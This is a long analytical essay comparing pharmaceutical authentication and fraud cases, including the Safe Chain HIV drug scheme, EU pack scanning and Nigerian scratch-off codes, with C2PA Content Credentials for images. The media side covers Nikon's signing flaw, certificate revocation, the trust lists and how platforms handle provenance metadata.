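These were allegations in a civil suit, but a criminal jury later heard the evidence against Safe Chain. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, between April 2020 and September 2021 the Boyds paid more than $92.8 million for more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV drugs, or roughly $3,300 a bottle, and resold them to pharmacies at a profit. Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid for the drugs.

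At least five black-market suppliers sold to Safe Chain. More than $35 million of the purchases came from Khaim's company, Boulevard 9229, and more than $42 million from another supplier, Gentek, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. Khaim testified that he bought bottles from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped them in cardboard boxes, some of which he took from the rubbish. One was a diaper box, and another held about $500,000 worth of medicine. Many of the bottles were dirty, scuffed or unsealed. Safe Chain sold the bottles to thousands of pharmacies with false paperwork showing that they came from legitimate distributors.

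By August 2020, four months into the scheme, some pharmacies had told Safe Chain that bottles contained entirely different drugs. It received at least a dozen such reports in all. One customer photographed a delivery, complained that the bottles did not meet safety standards and sent them back. A patient testified that he unknowingly took Seroquel, an antipsychotic, from his bottle and lost consciousness for 24 hours. In a related case, Janssen (2022), which makes the HIV drug Symtuza, argued that its packaging controls made it impossible for a genuine Symtuza bottle to contain anything else, so the wrong pills proved tampering.

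The purchases went on for another 13 months. Safe Chain's director of compliance testified that she had repeatedly warned the Boyds, and a second compliance manager testified that the brothers told her not to put concerns in writing. When the brothers asked their lawyers about their duty to report complaints to the FDA, they gave a misleading account, and many incidents never reached the agency. The pharmacies had raised their alarms with the seller, the one party with a reason to bury them. In the EU, a failed scan raises an alert in the verification system, so the wholesaler can't keep the alert to itself.

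In February 2024 Safe Chain agreed to pay Gilead $2.7 million. The deal also barred it from buying certain Gilead products, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*. On 29 October 2025 a jury in Florida convicted both Boyds of conspiracy and fraud, including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. In 2026 a judge sentenced Charles Boyd to 20 years in prison and Patrick Boyd to 18, and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. Brosius, who had pleaded guilty, received 97 months.

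### Genuine pills with a false history

Many of the bottles in Gilead's suit held the right medicine. One distributor, Scripts Wholesale, used this as a defence when it asked Judge Donnelly to unfreeze its savings account in 2023. Gilead alleged that all of the more than 54,000 Gilead bottles Scripts had sold since 2017 had fake pedigrees. Scripts answered that a suspect pedigree didn't make a genuine Gilead drug counterfeit. It argued that the bottles were "gray market" goods, genuine products sold outside the maker's chosen channels, and that Congress had not meant trademark law to cover those.

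Donnelly accepted the general rule that reselling a genuine product doesn't infringe its trademark. But courts make an exception if the resold product differs from the normal one in a way that would matter to a buyer, and even a slight difference can be enough. In her view, the made-up pedigrees created such a difference because they concealed that the bottles had been bought on the street and undermined a tool the manufacturer uses to trace and quickly recall its products.

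She therefore found that Gilead was likely to win and kept the account frozen, with almost $5.5 million in it. Buntz (2023), in *Gilead wins ruling in battle against alleged counterfeiters in HIV drug case*, concluded that a false pedigree alone can make a product counterfeit. That is a fair reading of her reasoning, but slightly stronger than what she had to decide. The ruling was preliminary, so a later trial could have reopened the question, and she also mentioned broken seals and sticky residue on the bottles.

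Two years later, another judge in the same court, Brian Cogan, was more cautious in Janssen's case. He ruled that bottles with fake caps and damaged labels infringed the company's trademarks. But he would not treat an invalid or missing pedigree as infringement without proof that pedigrees were part of an established quality-control procedure (Ritti, 2025, *Missing drug pedigrees not a ‘material difference’ under Lanham Act*). He left that question to a jury (MLex, 2025, *Janssen, Johnson & Johnson partly prevail in counterfeit HIV drug row*).

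The two judges disagree about whether a false history matters in itself or only if the manufacturer relies on the record. EU law is closer to Donnelly's view, since its definition of a falsified medicine covers a false history whatever the pills contain. Her reasoning also fits photographs fairly well. A real picture of a flood with an invented date is like a real pill with an invented pedigree, because the content is genuine but knowing the true history would have changed what the recipient did with it. Cogan's test would be harder to meet, because few publishers could yet show that they routinely check Content Credentials before using a picture.

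### What package-level records would have changed

Safe Chain made its sales before November 2023, when American law still required transaction records only for each lot. One bottle shows how much records for each package would have helped to stop the scheme.

Say Gilead sells bottle A to an authorised wholesaler, which sells it to a pharmacy in Miami. The pharmacist dispenses it to a patient, who sells it on the street. A collector relabels it, a shell company passes it to Safe Chain, and Safe Chain sells it to a pharmacy in Ohio.

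With lot-level records, the forger needs a real lot number and the name of an authorised wholesaler that might have handled the lot. Many other bottles share that lot number, so the Ohio pharmacy can't tell from the paperwork that this bottle's history is forged. With package-level records, the forged history has to show that the wholesaler sold bottle A to Safe Chain. The wholesaler's own files show a sale to Miami, so a single enquiry to the wholesaler would expose the forgery.

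However, somebody has to make the enquiry. An electronic record that Safe Chain sends to the Ohio pharmacy is still Safe Chain's own statement, and if the pharmacy only stores it, it won't find out whether the record is false. People who forge records will also tailor them to whatever the buyer checks. Gilead cites text messages that it alleges show the owner of Scripts telling a forger how to make it look as if Scripts had bought from an authorised distributor.

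The European check would probably have caught bottle A at the counter in Ohio. The Miami pharmacist would have decommissioned its number, so the second scan would have raised an alert, as scans of the falsified Ozempic pens did in 2023. Nobody would have needed to know the bottle's history or suspect the seller, and the check would have worked whether the bottle contained the right pills, the wrong pills or the pebbles that some patients found. But it works only if the first pharmacy scanned the bottle. If thieves take a bottle from a warehouse before any pharmacy dispenses it, its number may still be active. American-style records would then be more useful, because they show who was supposed to have the bottle.

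Package-level records would have helped investigators most. Shell companies can vanish, but their trading partners' files remain, and searching those files for a package's serial number would show where the companies' accounts of its history differ. The records would have done little about owners who ignored a dozen complaints and their own compliance staff.

A later case suggests that fakes can still get through. In March 2025, more than a year after the package-level requirement began, Gilead accused a pharmacy in Queens, New York, of selling counterfeit Biktarvy, one of its HIV drugs. Partnership for Safe Medicines reports that a patient alerted the company by phone because a sealed bottle was eight tablets short. Gilead's investigators then found an old lot number, a false expiry date and spelling mistakes on the label. The case was still open in early 2026.

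### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, its first product feature to support C2PA. The company aimed the service at media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. On 4 September Nikon confirmed a flaw. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that the camera could be made to sign an image it had not captured.

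Nikon had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Over the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed record falsely presented the pug as something the camera had photographed. This was worse than a signed photograph of a screen, where the record is true and the viewer misreads the picture.

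The certificate was genuine and the signature was mathematically correct, so checking them could not have revealed the problem. C2PA's list of threats already included a similar case, in which an attacker feeds false data to a camera before it signs. Authentication depends on the device using its key only when it should. A drug company is exposed in the same way if someone on its packing line puts valid codes on the wrong tablets.

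Nikon then went beyond suspension and revoked every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* includes the company's email to registered users, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms the revocation. Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of where the pictures came from. Early users who had photographed only real events lost their proof too.

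Revocation was necessary because suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. A dishonest seller can exploit such a delay. According to Donnelly, Scripts Wholesale sold a pharmacy all 370 of its remaining Gilead bottles from one supplier two days after the FDA told Scripts that the supplier was under investigation.

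Even after revocation, some checking tools went on accepting the pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the standard software for reading credentials could check whether a certificate had been revoked but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fake pictures failed. Nikon could not change the default because other people maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one of the tools to turn the check on, and he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

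The default exists partly to protect privacy. To look up a certificate, a tool has to query its issuer, and according to C2PA's technical specification, this can reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. The specification therefore makes the query optional, and a tool that skips it adds a note saying so, which counts as information and not as a failure. Avoiding network requests also lets Encypher, a checking tool, work offline and always give the same result for the same file, trust list and time. However, it can detect a revocation only if the manifest contains the issuer's answer.

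A pharmacist's scan can't skip the check for revocation, because the scan verifies a drug only by looking it up. In media, the tools that most need to detect a revocation may never check for one.

heise online complained that C2PA apparently had no global recall for certificates, and suggested that member companies should test each other's camera software for such gaps before release, even at the cost of later launches. The column also judged that the actual damage was probably small, because few people used the system yet. That seems right, though the same flaw in a widely used phone would have been a much bigger problem.

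### Who gets onto the trust list

C2PA's main answer to unreliable signers is its conformance programme, which it launched on 4 June 2025, before the Nikon flaw came to light. The programme covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, from a group that Adobe and others founded to promote the standard, describes what a camera or software maker has to do:

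1. It signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It describes its product's security, including how the product generates and stores its keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse.
3. It supplies diagrams and documentation as evidence and answers questions from the programme's staff.
4. If it passes, C2PA adds the product to a public list, and an authority on the trust list can issue certificates for it.

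The product's certificate records a security level, which the programme calls an assurance level, of either 1 or 2. Level 2 means greater confidence that whatever the product signs reflects its intended behaviour, as it failed to do in the Nikon case. An individual device may get a lower level than the best its model can achieve. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach level 2.

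How much the listing proves depends on who checked the evidence. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk given shortly before the launch, reports that applicants in the first phase would themselves declare that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls the listing an independent signal that a product works correctly. That claim has some support, since staff do review documents, but this is much weaker than a state inspector visiting a drug factory. A review of diagrams might well miss a flaw like Nikon's, which Horshack found by using the camera.

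The programme is also still small. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Products outside the programme can still sign files, so the guidance distinguishes a "valid" credential, which is intact but may come from a signer who is not on the trust list, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is on it. The word "valid" is unfortunate, because most people would take it to mean that they can rely on the credential. A forger who makes up a certificate can produce a file that counts as valid.

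Before the official list existed, C2PA's public Verify website used an interim list, which C2PA describes as unofficial and internally maintained. C2PA closed it to new entries on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it remain usable until they expire, and files signed while those certificates were current will always count as valid under the older rules. The arrangement is meant to push companies towards the new programme without breaking products that people already own.

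If C2PA makes no updates to the frozen list, it presumably doesn't remove anyone either. The only remedy for a careless signer on that list would then be to revoke their certificates, and many tools don't check for revocation. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, written after the freeze, allows checking tools to use both lists as long as they show users which one a signer is on. According to the same page, Verify was still using the interim list.

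### Files signed before a revocation

When a signer loses its certificate, people still hold the files it signed honestly. A news agency with ten years of signed photographs would lose its whole archive if revoking one key invalidated everything. The specification avoids this by asking whether the certificate was good when the file was signed, which a tool can establish only from a trusted time-stamp. The signer can also store the issuer's confirmation that the certificate was good at the time. The result depends on what the manifest contains and on whether the tool makes the online lookup:

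| What the manifest contains | Tool that looks up revocation | Tool that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp and a stored confirmation, both from before the revocation | Accepts, with no need for a lookup | Accepts |
| Time-stamp from before the revocation, no confirmation | Accepts | Accepts |
| Time-stamp from after the revocation, no confirmation | Rejects | Accepts |
| Neither | Rejects | Accepts until the certificate expires |

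Revoking a certificate from a set date works well when a key is stolen. If a thief takes an agency's key in March and the issuer revokes the certificate as of that date, the agency's earlier files stay valid, and tools that check the certificate's status reject the thief's files. It is much less useful against a flaw that was there from the start. On a camera like the Z6III, a genuine picture and a fake could both carry time-stamps from the first week of September, so no rule based on dates can separate them.

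The issuer could set the revocation time back to the day the service began. Tools that make the lookup would then reject everything in the table's second row, including genuine pictures, which is the outcome Nikon announced to its users. Files in the first row would still pass, because a tool that finds a satisfactory confirmation in the manifest does not need to check again. That confirmation protects an archive of genuine pictures, but it would also protect a fake signed before anyone noticed the flaw.

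The EU repositories avoid this dilemma because they can retire one pack's number without affecting the others, whereas revocation can't be limited to a single picture.

### Prison for a wholesaler, revocation for a signer

The Boyds will spend much of their lives in prison. American law treats their false paperwork as serious in its own right. Introducing misbranded drugs into commerce carried a maximum sentence of three years per count, while conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation carried a maximum of 15. A wholesaler also needs a licence, and the licensing authority can revoke it, which ends the business.

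C2PA has no comparable powers. It can remove a product from its list and use whatever rights its legal agreement gives it, and a certificate issuer can revoke a certificate. Ordinary fraud law, which applied to the Boyds, also covers anyone who uses a signed fake to steal money, but C2PA is an industry coalition and can't make signing a false manifest a crime. Nikon is a poor test of how well these measures deter people, because it made a mistake and had every reason to fix it. A company that sold signatures on request would be a better test, and it might not worry much about losing a certificate if it could get another under a new name. Gilead described this pattern among the shell companies that supplied its distributors. The legal agreement and the evidence requirement make it harder to return under a new name, and they are the main obstacle as long as reviewers mostly read documents.

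Defenders of the media scheme can reply that a certificate can be withdrawn much faster than a licence. Nikon suspended its service within about a day of confirming the flaw and revoked its certificates within the month. By contrast, the jury convicted Safe Chain's owners more than five years after pharmacies first complained to the company about wrong drugs in August 2020. Quick revocation may prevent more harm than a harsher penalty imposed after the goods are gone.

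The comparison is partly fair, but it makes the certificate look better than it is. Courts can also act quickly once someone brings them evidence. Donnelly recounts that in October 2021 another judge froze Scripts' assets and banned it from trading in Gilead products on the same day, after hearing only Gilead's side. The deception took years to discover because the people who knew about it were hiding it. Nikon learned of its flaw in eight days because the person who found it made it public. If he had sold fake pictures instead, the certificates would have stayed valid for as long as he kept the flaw secret.

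A fast withdrawal also helps only if it reaches the people who check. A wholesaler without a licence can't lawfully sell to any pharmacy in the country, but Nikon's revocation took effect only in the tools that checked for it.

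## Where the check happens and who makes it

The 2011 EU Directive that made safety features compulsory did not specify who would have to scan them. A pack may pass through several warehouses on its way to a pharmacy, and someone could check it at each stop. The Directive exempted nobody in advance and left the European Commission to find the most cost-effective arrangement.

### Scanning once, sometimes or every time

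The European Commission asked the drug trade and the public for their views from November 2011 to April 2012. In 2015 it published a comparison of the options, called an impact assessment. In every option the manufacturer uploads the number and the pharmacist checks it out. The options differ in what wholesalers do in between:

| Wholesalers scan | Cost to wholesalers per year | Commission's rating for effectiveness | Commission's rating for efficiency |
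|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Low | High |
| Packs at higher risk | €33–36 million | High | Medium |
| Every pack | About €636 million | Not rated | Not rated |

The Commission called the scanning of every pack "track and trace", by which it meant repeated checks against the repository, not the records of each sale that American law requires.

If only pharmacists scan, a fake can travel for months before anybody checks it. In 2013 a Romanian wholesaler distributed fake interferons, drugs that act on the immune system. A German parallel importer detected them in September, two months before Romanian pharmacies did. After such a delay, it is very hard to find out where the fakes entered the supply chain. A warehouse scan can also catch a fake that the pharmacist later fails to scan.

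Scanning every pack was rejected because of its cost. The Commission's summary of the consultation says that it would add no "real additional patient safety", presumably because the pharmacist scans the pack anyway. Yet a table in the same summary gives this option the highest mark for benefits, so whoever scored it evidently expected some added benefit. Wholesalers, who would have paid, objected most. Their association, GIRP, supplied much of the evidence on their costs, so the estimates may be too high.

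GIRP estimated that risky packs, meaning returns and purchases from other wholesalers, number 376 million a year, or 3.17% of the packs its main members handle. Wholesalers therefore scan only these packs, which costs roughly an eighteenth as much as scanning every pack.

The Commission concluded that this option was the most effective and efficient, although it had rated the pharmacy-only check higher on efficiency. The choice is still easy to defend, since €33 million is less than 0.1% of the value added by the wholesale trade in medicines in 2009.

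The consultation paper had proposed random checks at wholesalers, and Europe's consumer organisations supported them in BEUC's *Implementation of EU legislation to combat falsified medicines* (2012). Random checks are likely to catch a large consignment of fakes even if wholesalers scan few packs. Suppose they scan one pack in a hundred, and 199 fakes with inactive codes come through, as many as in one shipment of the falsified Ozempic. The chance of scanning at least one fake is 1 − 0.99^199, or about 86%. With only five fakes, it falls to about 5%. Most of the scans would also go to packs straight from the factory, where forgers have had little opportunity to slip in fakes. But forgers can't plan around random checks, whereas anyone can read in the Regulation which packs a wholesaler may leave unscanned.

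Each check also creates a record of a business's activity. Prescrire (2012), a French journal that reviews medicines independently of their makers, warned that drug companies could use data on what each pharmacy dispenses to monitor their promotion and their sales representatives. The Commission answered that only the authorities and the party that made a check should see the record.

### American records at every sale

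American law spreads the work of checking drugs across the whole supply chain. This approach grew out of the paper pedigree, a record of a drug's history. In a 2004 report, the FDA said that paper was the only way to pass on that history when Congress first required it. Radio tags, which can be scanned without a line of sight, were expected to provide an electronic pedigree at lower cost, so the agency continued to suspend some of its own pedigree rules to let companies work on the electronic version.

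According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EC seeks industry feedback to shape serialisation policy* (2011), an American study of 2008 estimated that track and trace with barcodes and radio tags would cost up to $110,000 per pharmacy. The European Commission estimated at most €530 a year for a community pharmacy that only checks packs out. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the European one spreads the investment over several years and the American one includes radio equipment, though Congress eventually settled for printed barcodes. Still, a gap this wide probably reflects a difference in the work required.

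If a box goes from the manufacturer to wholesaler A, then to wholesaler B, and then to a pharmacy in the EU, A scans nothing, B normally scans the box because it bought from another wholesaler, and the pharmacist checks it out. On the same route in the United States, each of the three sellers must give the buyer a record of the sale. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that manufacturers must also keep their records of product identifiers for at least six years. According to FDA guidance, the law requires manufacturers, wholesalers, repackagers and pharmacies to have systems for verifying products.

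The European design depends on one person at the end of the chain to scan the box honestly, while the American design depends on everyone who handles it, including dishonest wholesalers like Safe Chain. For countries that build a central system, USAID Global Health Supply Chain Program's *Key Considerations for Centralized Traceability Approaches* (2022) describes a check at the end of the chain, followed by an update of the pack's status, as the minimum for verification.

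### What makes the pharmacist a good checkpoint

When the European Commission compared the options, the EU had about 170,000 pharmacies and some 2,000 wholesale sites, so pharmacies were few only compared with patients. But nearly every prescription medicine passes through a pharmacy, while wholesalers that stock a full range handle only about three quarters. European pharmacies dispense 18 billion prescription medicines a year by the Commission's count, or more than 100,000 each on average. Equipment that costs €530 a year therefore adds about half a cent to each medicine, whereas a patient who collects ten packs a year could not justify buying it.

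Pharmacists can also lose their licence, and the repository identifies who is making each query. But a licence doesn't help anyone recognise a good fake. Hamill, Hampshire and colleagues (2019) report in *Managing uncertainty in medicine quality in Ghana* that a pharmacist in Accra struggled to tell genuine medicines from the fakes that local distributors sold. European pharmacists also have a scanner and a connection to the manufacturer's record.

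That equipment was cheap partly because many European pharmacies already scanned packs for reimbursement. Respondents to the consultation estimated that a new scanner would cost €250–300 and a software upgrade €50–200. The new barcode can also carry the reimbursement number, so one scan serves for both the authenticity check and reimbursement. The Commission expected pharmacies' yearly software costs to stay about the same.

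A legal duty to verify medicines matters as much as the equipment for doing it. Before the EU scheme, Belgium let pharmacies decide whether to use its authentication system, and they verified only a small number of medicines. Italy and Greece had numbered packs that nobody verified. Article 25 of the European Commission's Regulation required everyone who supplies medicines to the public to verify them, though some pharmacists still don't.

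Finally, the pharmacist handles the pack before the patient takes the medicine, and can set it aside. This is probably the most valuable feature, because a check made after the harm can protect only later patients. Refusing a fake also costs the pharmacist little, since a wholesaler that has bought falsified medicines must replace them with genuine ones at its own expense.

### Buyers who check for themselves

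In Ghana most people buy essential medicines privately, from pharmacies, small drug stores, market stalls or travelling pedlars. Hamill and colleagues interviewed 220 people there in 2016 and 2017, mostly buyers and sellers of medicines. The national regulator had eight staff to inspect a region of more than 2.2 million people, so buyers largely had to protect themselves. They read expiry dates, compared the box with the inner packaging and looked at the markings on pills. One young man rubbed pills between his fingers to see whether they crumbled.

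Buyers are badly placed to check a medicine themselves. The seller usually knows more about where it came from, and the buyer suffers most if it is bad. The buyer is also often ill, or buying for someone who is, and so has little time to shop around.

Scratch-off codes are meant to let buyers check whether a pack is genuine. The manufacturer puts a label on the pack with a code under an opaque layer. The buyer scratches off the layer, sends the code by free text message and receives a reply with the result. mPedigree offers the service in Ghana and Nigeria, according to *Developed-developing country partnerships*. A competitor, Sproxil, started in 2009. Its spokesman, quoted in the *News* column of a health journal, reported 29 million checks by 2016.

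That is about four million checks a year. Even if all of them had come from Nigeria, that would be roughly one a year for every 45 people. The total doesn't show what share of buyers with a coded pack sent the code, or how many fakes the replies identified.

Nigeria's drug regulator, NAFDAC, made such codes part of an official scheme, and *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* describes a test of it. The researchers bought 260 samples of medicines from 62 pharmacies, shops and market sellers in two states and had them analysed in a laboratory. They then scratched off the codes they found and sent them in, except for one from a provider outside the official scheme.

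Of the 131 samples that should have carried a code, only 38 (29%) had one. The researchers sent 45 codes and received 43 replies, after an average of 38 seconds. One reply correctly stated that the product had expired, and the other 42 confirmed the product as genuine. Half of these 42 gave no product name or other detail. Three described tablets as "Triclav Syrup", a liquid antibiotic.

The replies were therefore right about origin, as far as anyone could tell, but the system sometimes confirmed the same code twice, which is a more serious fault. Each code should work only once, like the number on an EU pack. When the researchers sent 16 codes a second time, eight were correctly reported as already used, four were confirmed as genuine again, and four got no reply. A European repository with the same fault would let copies of the same pack through at different pharmacies.

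The scheme caught none of the nine samples that the laboratory found to be falsified or probably falsified, and none of the nine carried a code. A buyer who insisted on a code would have avoided all of them. But eight of the nine were supposed to be chloroquine, metronidazole or cotrimoxazole, and none of the 58 samples of these medicines had a code, so that buyer could not have bought any of the three.

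This happened even though Nigerian law requires a code on all antimalarials, including chloroquine, according to *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?*. The same article warns that codes may give buyers false assurance, because a medicine can be properly registered and still be of poor quality. In the Nigerian sample, three medicines that passed the code check missed the quality standard by a moderate amount.

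People can learn to check. In the early 2000s NAFDAC's "Operation Shine your Eyes" media campaign urged buyers to look for its registration number on the pack. According to *Tackling the blind spot of poor-quality medicines in Universal Health Coverage*, it became uncommon to buy medicine without asking for the number. But the number identifies a product, not an individual pack, and anybody can print one. In the later test, all four samples that contained none of the stated drug carried a registration number, but three of the numbers did not exist and the fourth belonged to a different medicine. Buyers had learnt to ask for a number but not to look it up, so forgers only had to print one.

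Careful reading would have done better here, because some of the Nigerian fakes had their main ingredient misspelled on the label. *Can public education campaigns equitably counter the use of substandard and falsified medical products* reports that campaigns in Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Uganda in 2020–21 asked the public to look for spelling mistakes. Checking spelling works only against careless forgers, because spelling is the easiest thing for them to correct.

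### Who could be media's pharmacist

A photograph passes through several hands that could check its Content Credentials, but none of them has all five of the pharmacist's advantages:

| Checker | Few in number | Licensed | Equipped | Bound by law to check | Can stop the item in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist (EU) | Yes, compared with patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform, at upload | Yes, a handful dominate | No | Yes, but they read different formats | Only beginning | Yes |
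| Newsroom | Fairly | Rarely | Some are | No | Yes, for its own audience |
| Browser or operating system | Yes, a handful dominate | No | Could be | No | Only as the picture appears |
| Viewer | No | No | Rarely | No | Can only disbelieve it or not share it |

The platform comes closest to the pharmacist's role. It receives the whole file before any audience sees it, and it has the engineers to build a check. But it has no licence that could be revoked, and laws in California, the EU and elsewhere are only beginning to impose duties on it. It also lacks the pharmacist's motive, since a gripping fake photograph attracts viewers just as well as a genuine one.

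A pack normally stops circulating once the patient has it, but anyone can download a picture from one platform and post it on another an hour later. Media therefore have no end of the chain where one check would be enough, and every upload needs its own. This resembles the scanning of every pack at every warehouse, which the Commission rejected. For medicines, much of the cost lay in unpacking pallets, scanning boxes and finding warehouse space. A computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so the main objection to repeated checks largely disappears. Repeated checks still require each platform to pass the manifest on to the next.

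A newsroom can ask the photographer for the original file, which no platform does routinely. It then gets the manifest intact, and an editor who has doubts can leave the picture out. Newsrooms also answer to the courts and to their readers for what they publish. Most democracies don't license them, for the good reason that a government could then close the ones it disliked. Their main limit is that a picture posted straight from a phone to social media never passes an editor.

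A browser or a phone's operating system could check pictures from any source and show the result in the same way everywhere. Browsers already do something similar when they warn about a website with a bad certificate. But a browser gets the file only after the platform has processed it, and can't check a manifest the platform has removed. It also can't check pictures that people view in a platform's own app. Browser checks would be worth having, but most of their value depends on platforms keeping the manifest.

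That leaves the viewer to make the check, and tools for this now exist. In May 2026 OpenAI previewed a public website that checks whether OpenAI's own systems made a picture (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The site searches an uploaded picture for Content Credentials and for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI now adds to its images. A screenshot removes the Content Credentials, but the watermark can survive it. If the site finds neither signal, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed them. At launch the site covered only OpenAI's output, so it could not confirm that a press photograph was genuine.

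Like a Nigerian with a scratch-off code, the viewer has to start the check himself. He must become suspicious, save the picture, find the right site and interpret the answer. He also has less reason to check, because believing a false picture of a riot usually does him no harm, whereas a patient who takes a fake antimalarial may die of malaria. If sick people with a free text service check as seldom as Sproxil's figures suggest, few people scrolling through a feed will check. The tool will probably be most useful to journalists and other professionals. Since July, OpenAI has also let organisations build the check into their own systems, which moves the work from the viewer to the newsroom or platform.

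### What platforms do with marked files

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and described it as made with generative AI, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, which described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared only to people who opened the video's description.

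The test used a single video clip. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so they broke no promise by not labeling the clip. The removal of the credentials is more damaging, because it happened on every platform and left later checkers nothing to use.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or just over 30%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

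Part of the explanation is that many platforms use the records internally but don't display them, as Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told Indicator. This is like a pharmacist scanning a box of medicine and handing it over without telling the patient the result.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

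The tools and the platforms often use different formats. IPTC worked out the pattern from the March results. Meta's generator marks its images in an older metadata field that IPTC maintains, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in different versions of a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn read the manifests but not the older field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the older field and OpenAI's version of the manifest but not Google's. The two leaders therefore each recognised output from two of the three companies, which would produce a score of about 67% if Indicator posted similar numbers from each. Instagram apparently read only the older field.

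The European Commission had considered a similar problem for medicines. It argued that if manufacturers could choose their own type of barcode, pharmacies would need several kinds of scanner and would find it harder to check every pack, so it prescribed one type of barcode and one set of contents for the whole EU. The platforms' failures seem to result much more from leaving that choice to each company than from a limit of the technology. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and need only the will.

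These audits measured labels on AI-made content, so they bear on genuine photographs only by showing whether the signal survives upload to a platform. The Washington Post's small test is more informative about this than Indicator's large ones, because a platform that removes the manifest from a Sora video presumably removes it from a press photographer's video too. Indicator's percentages are harder to apply to genuine photographs. A platform can read a manifest, add a label and then discard the manifest. It can also label a video without reading any manifest, as TikTok can when its own tool made the video. The 67% is therefore not an estimate of how many genuine pictures would keep their credentials.

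YouTube labels some genuine footage "Captured with a camera" in the video's expanded description, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*. To qualify, the creator must record with a device or app that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard. The video loses the label if a single edit breaks the chain of records, or if it is saved even once somewhere that doesn't support the standard. The first video to carry the label came from Truepic, a company that sells authentication technology.

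A viewer who sees the notice relies on YouTube's check, much as a patient relies on the pharmacist's. That is reasonable as long as the viewer stays on YouTube. If YouTube removes the manifest after reading it, as it did with the Sora clip, a copy posted elsewhere has no proof of its origin. Neither the Post nor Indicator tested genuine camera footage, so their results don't show how often the notice appears on videos that qualify for it.

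## False alarms and the meaning of a missing mark

A pharmacist or viewer has little to decide when a mark is valid. The harder cases are items whose mark fails its check and items with no mark. European pharmacies have dealt with failed checks for years, and nearly all the packs involved seem to have been genuine.

### How many alerts there are for each fake

The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, slides from the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub. In December 2025 the alert rate was 0.08%, or one alert per 1,250 transactions, against a target of less than 0.05%. At 0.08%, 14 billion transactions would produce about 11 million alerts a year.

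By comparison, the European Commission counted 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and its 2024 report, or about two a year. That is roughly 5.5 million alerts per confirmed case.

The ratio is crude, and most of its flaws make it too high. One case can involve many packs, and one consignment of the falsified Ozempic contained 199. The 11 cases cover only medicines that the EU authorises centrally. National authorities handle the rest, and they classify cases so differently that the Commission considers it impossible to add them up. Some fakes may also have gone unnoticed.

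The number of alerts is also uncertain because it depends on what the rate counts. PSI's *Falsified Medicines Directive* (2023), a notice from Ireland's pharmacy regulator, defines the Irish rate as the alerts caused by pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers divided by the number of scans they make. This excludes alerts from manufacturers' own transactions. If the European rate works the same way and the 14 billion transactions include manufacturers' ones, there are fewer than 11 million alerts. Some suspicious results also never count as alerts. In Germany, ABDA explains, a pharmacist who only looks up a used number sees that it is inactive, but this raises no alarm. The alarm comes when somebody tries to decommission the pack a second time.

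The ratio may be too low because scans did not necessarily expose all 11 cases. According to EMA's *Falsified medicines*, drug companies must report any falsification they detect, however they find it.

The conclusion would hold even if there were ten times as many cases as EMA confirmed, each involving 200 packs, and every pack set off an alert. That would make 4,000 true alerts a year, or about one in every 2,800 alerts. A pharmacist who assumed every alert was a mistake would still be right more than 99.9% of the time.

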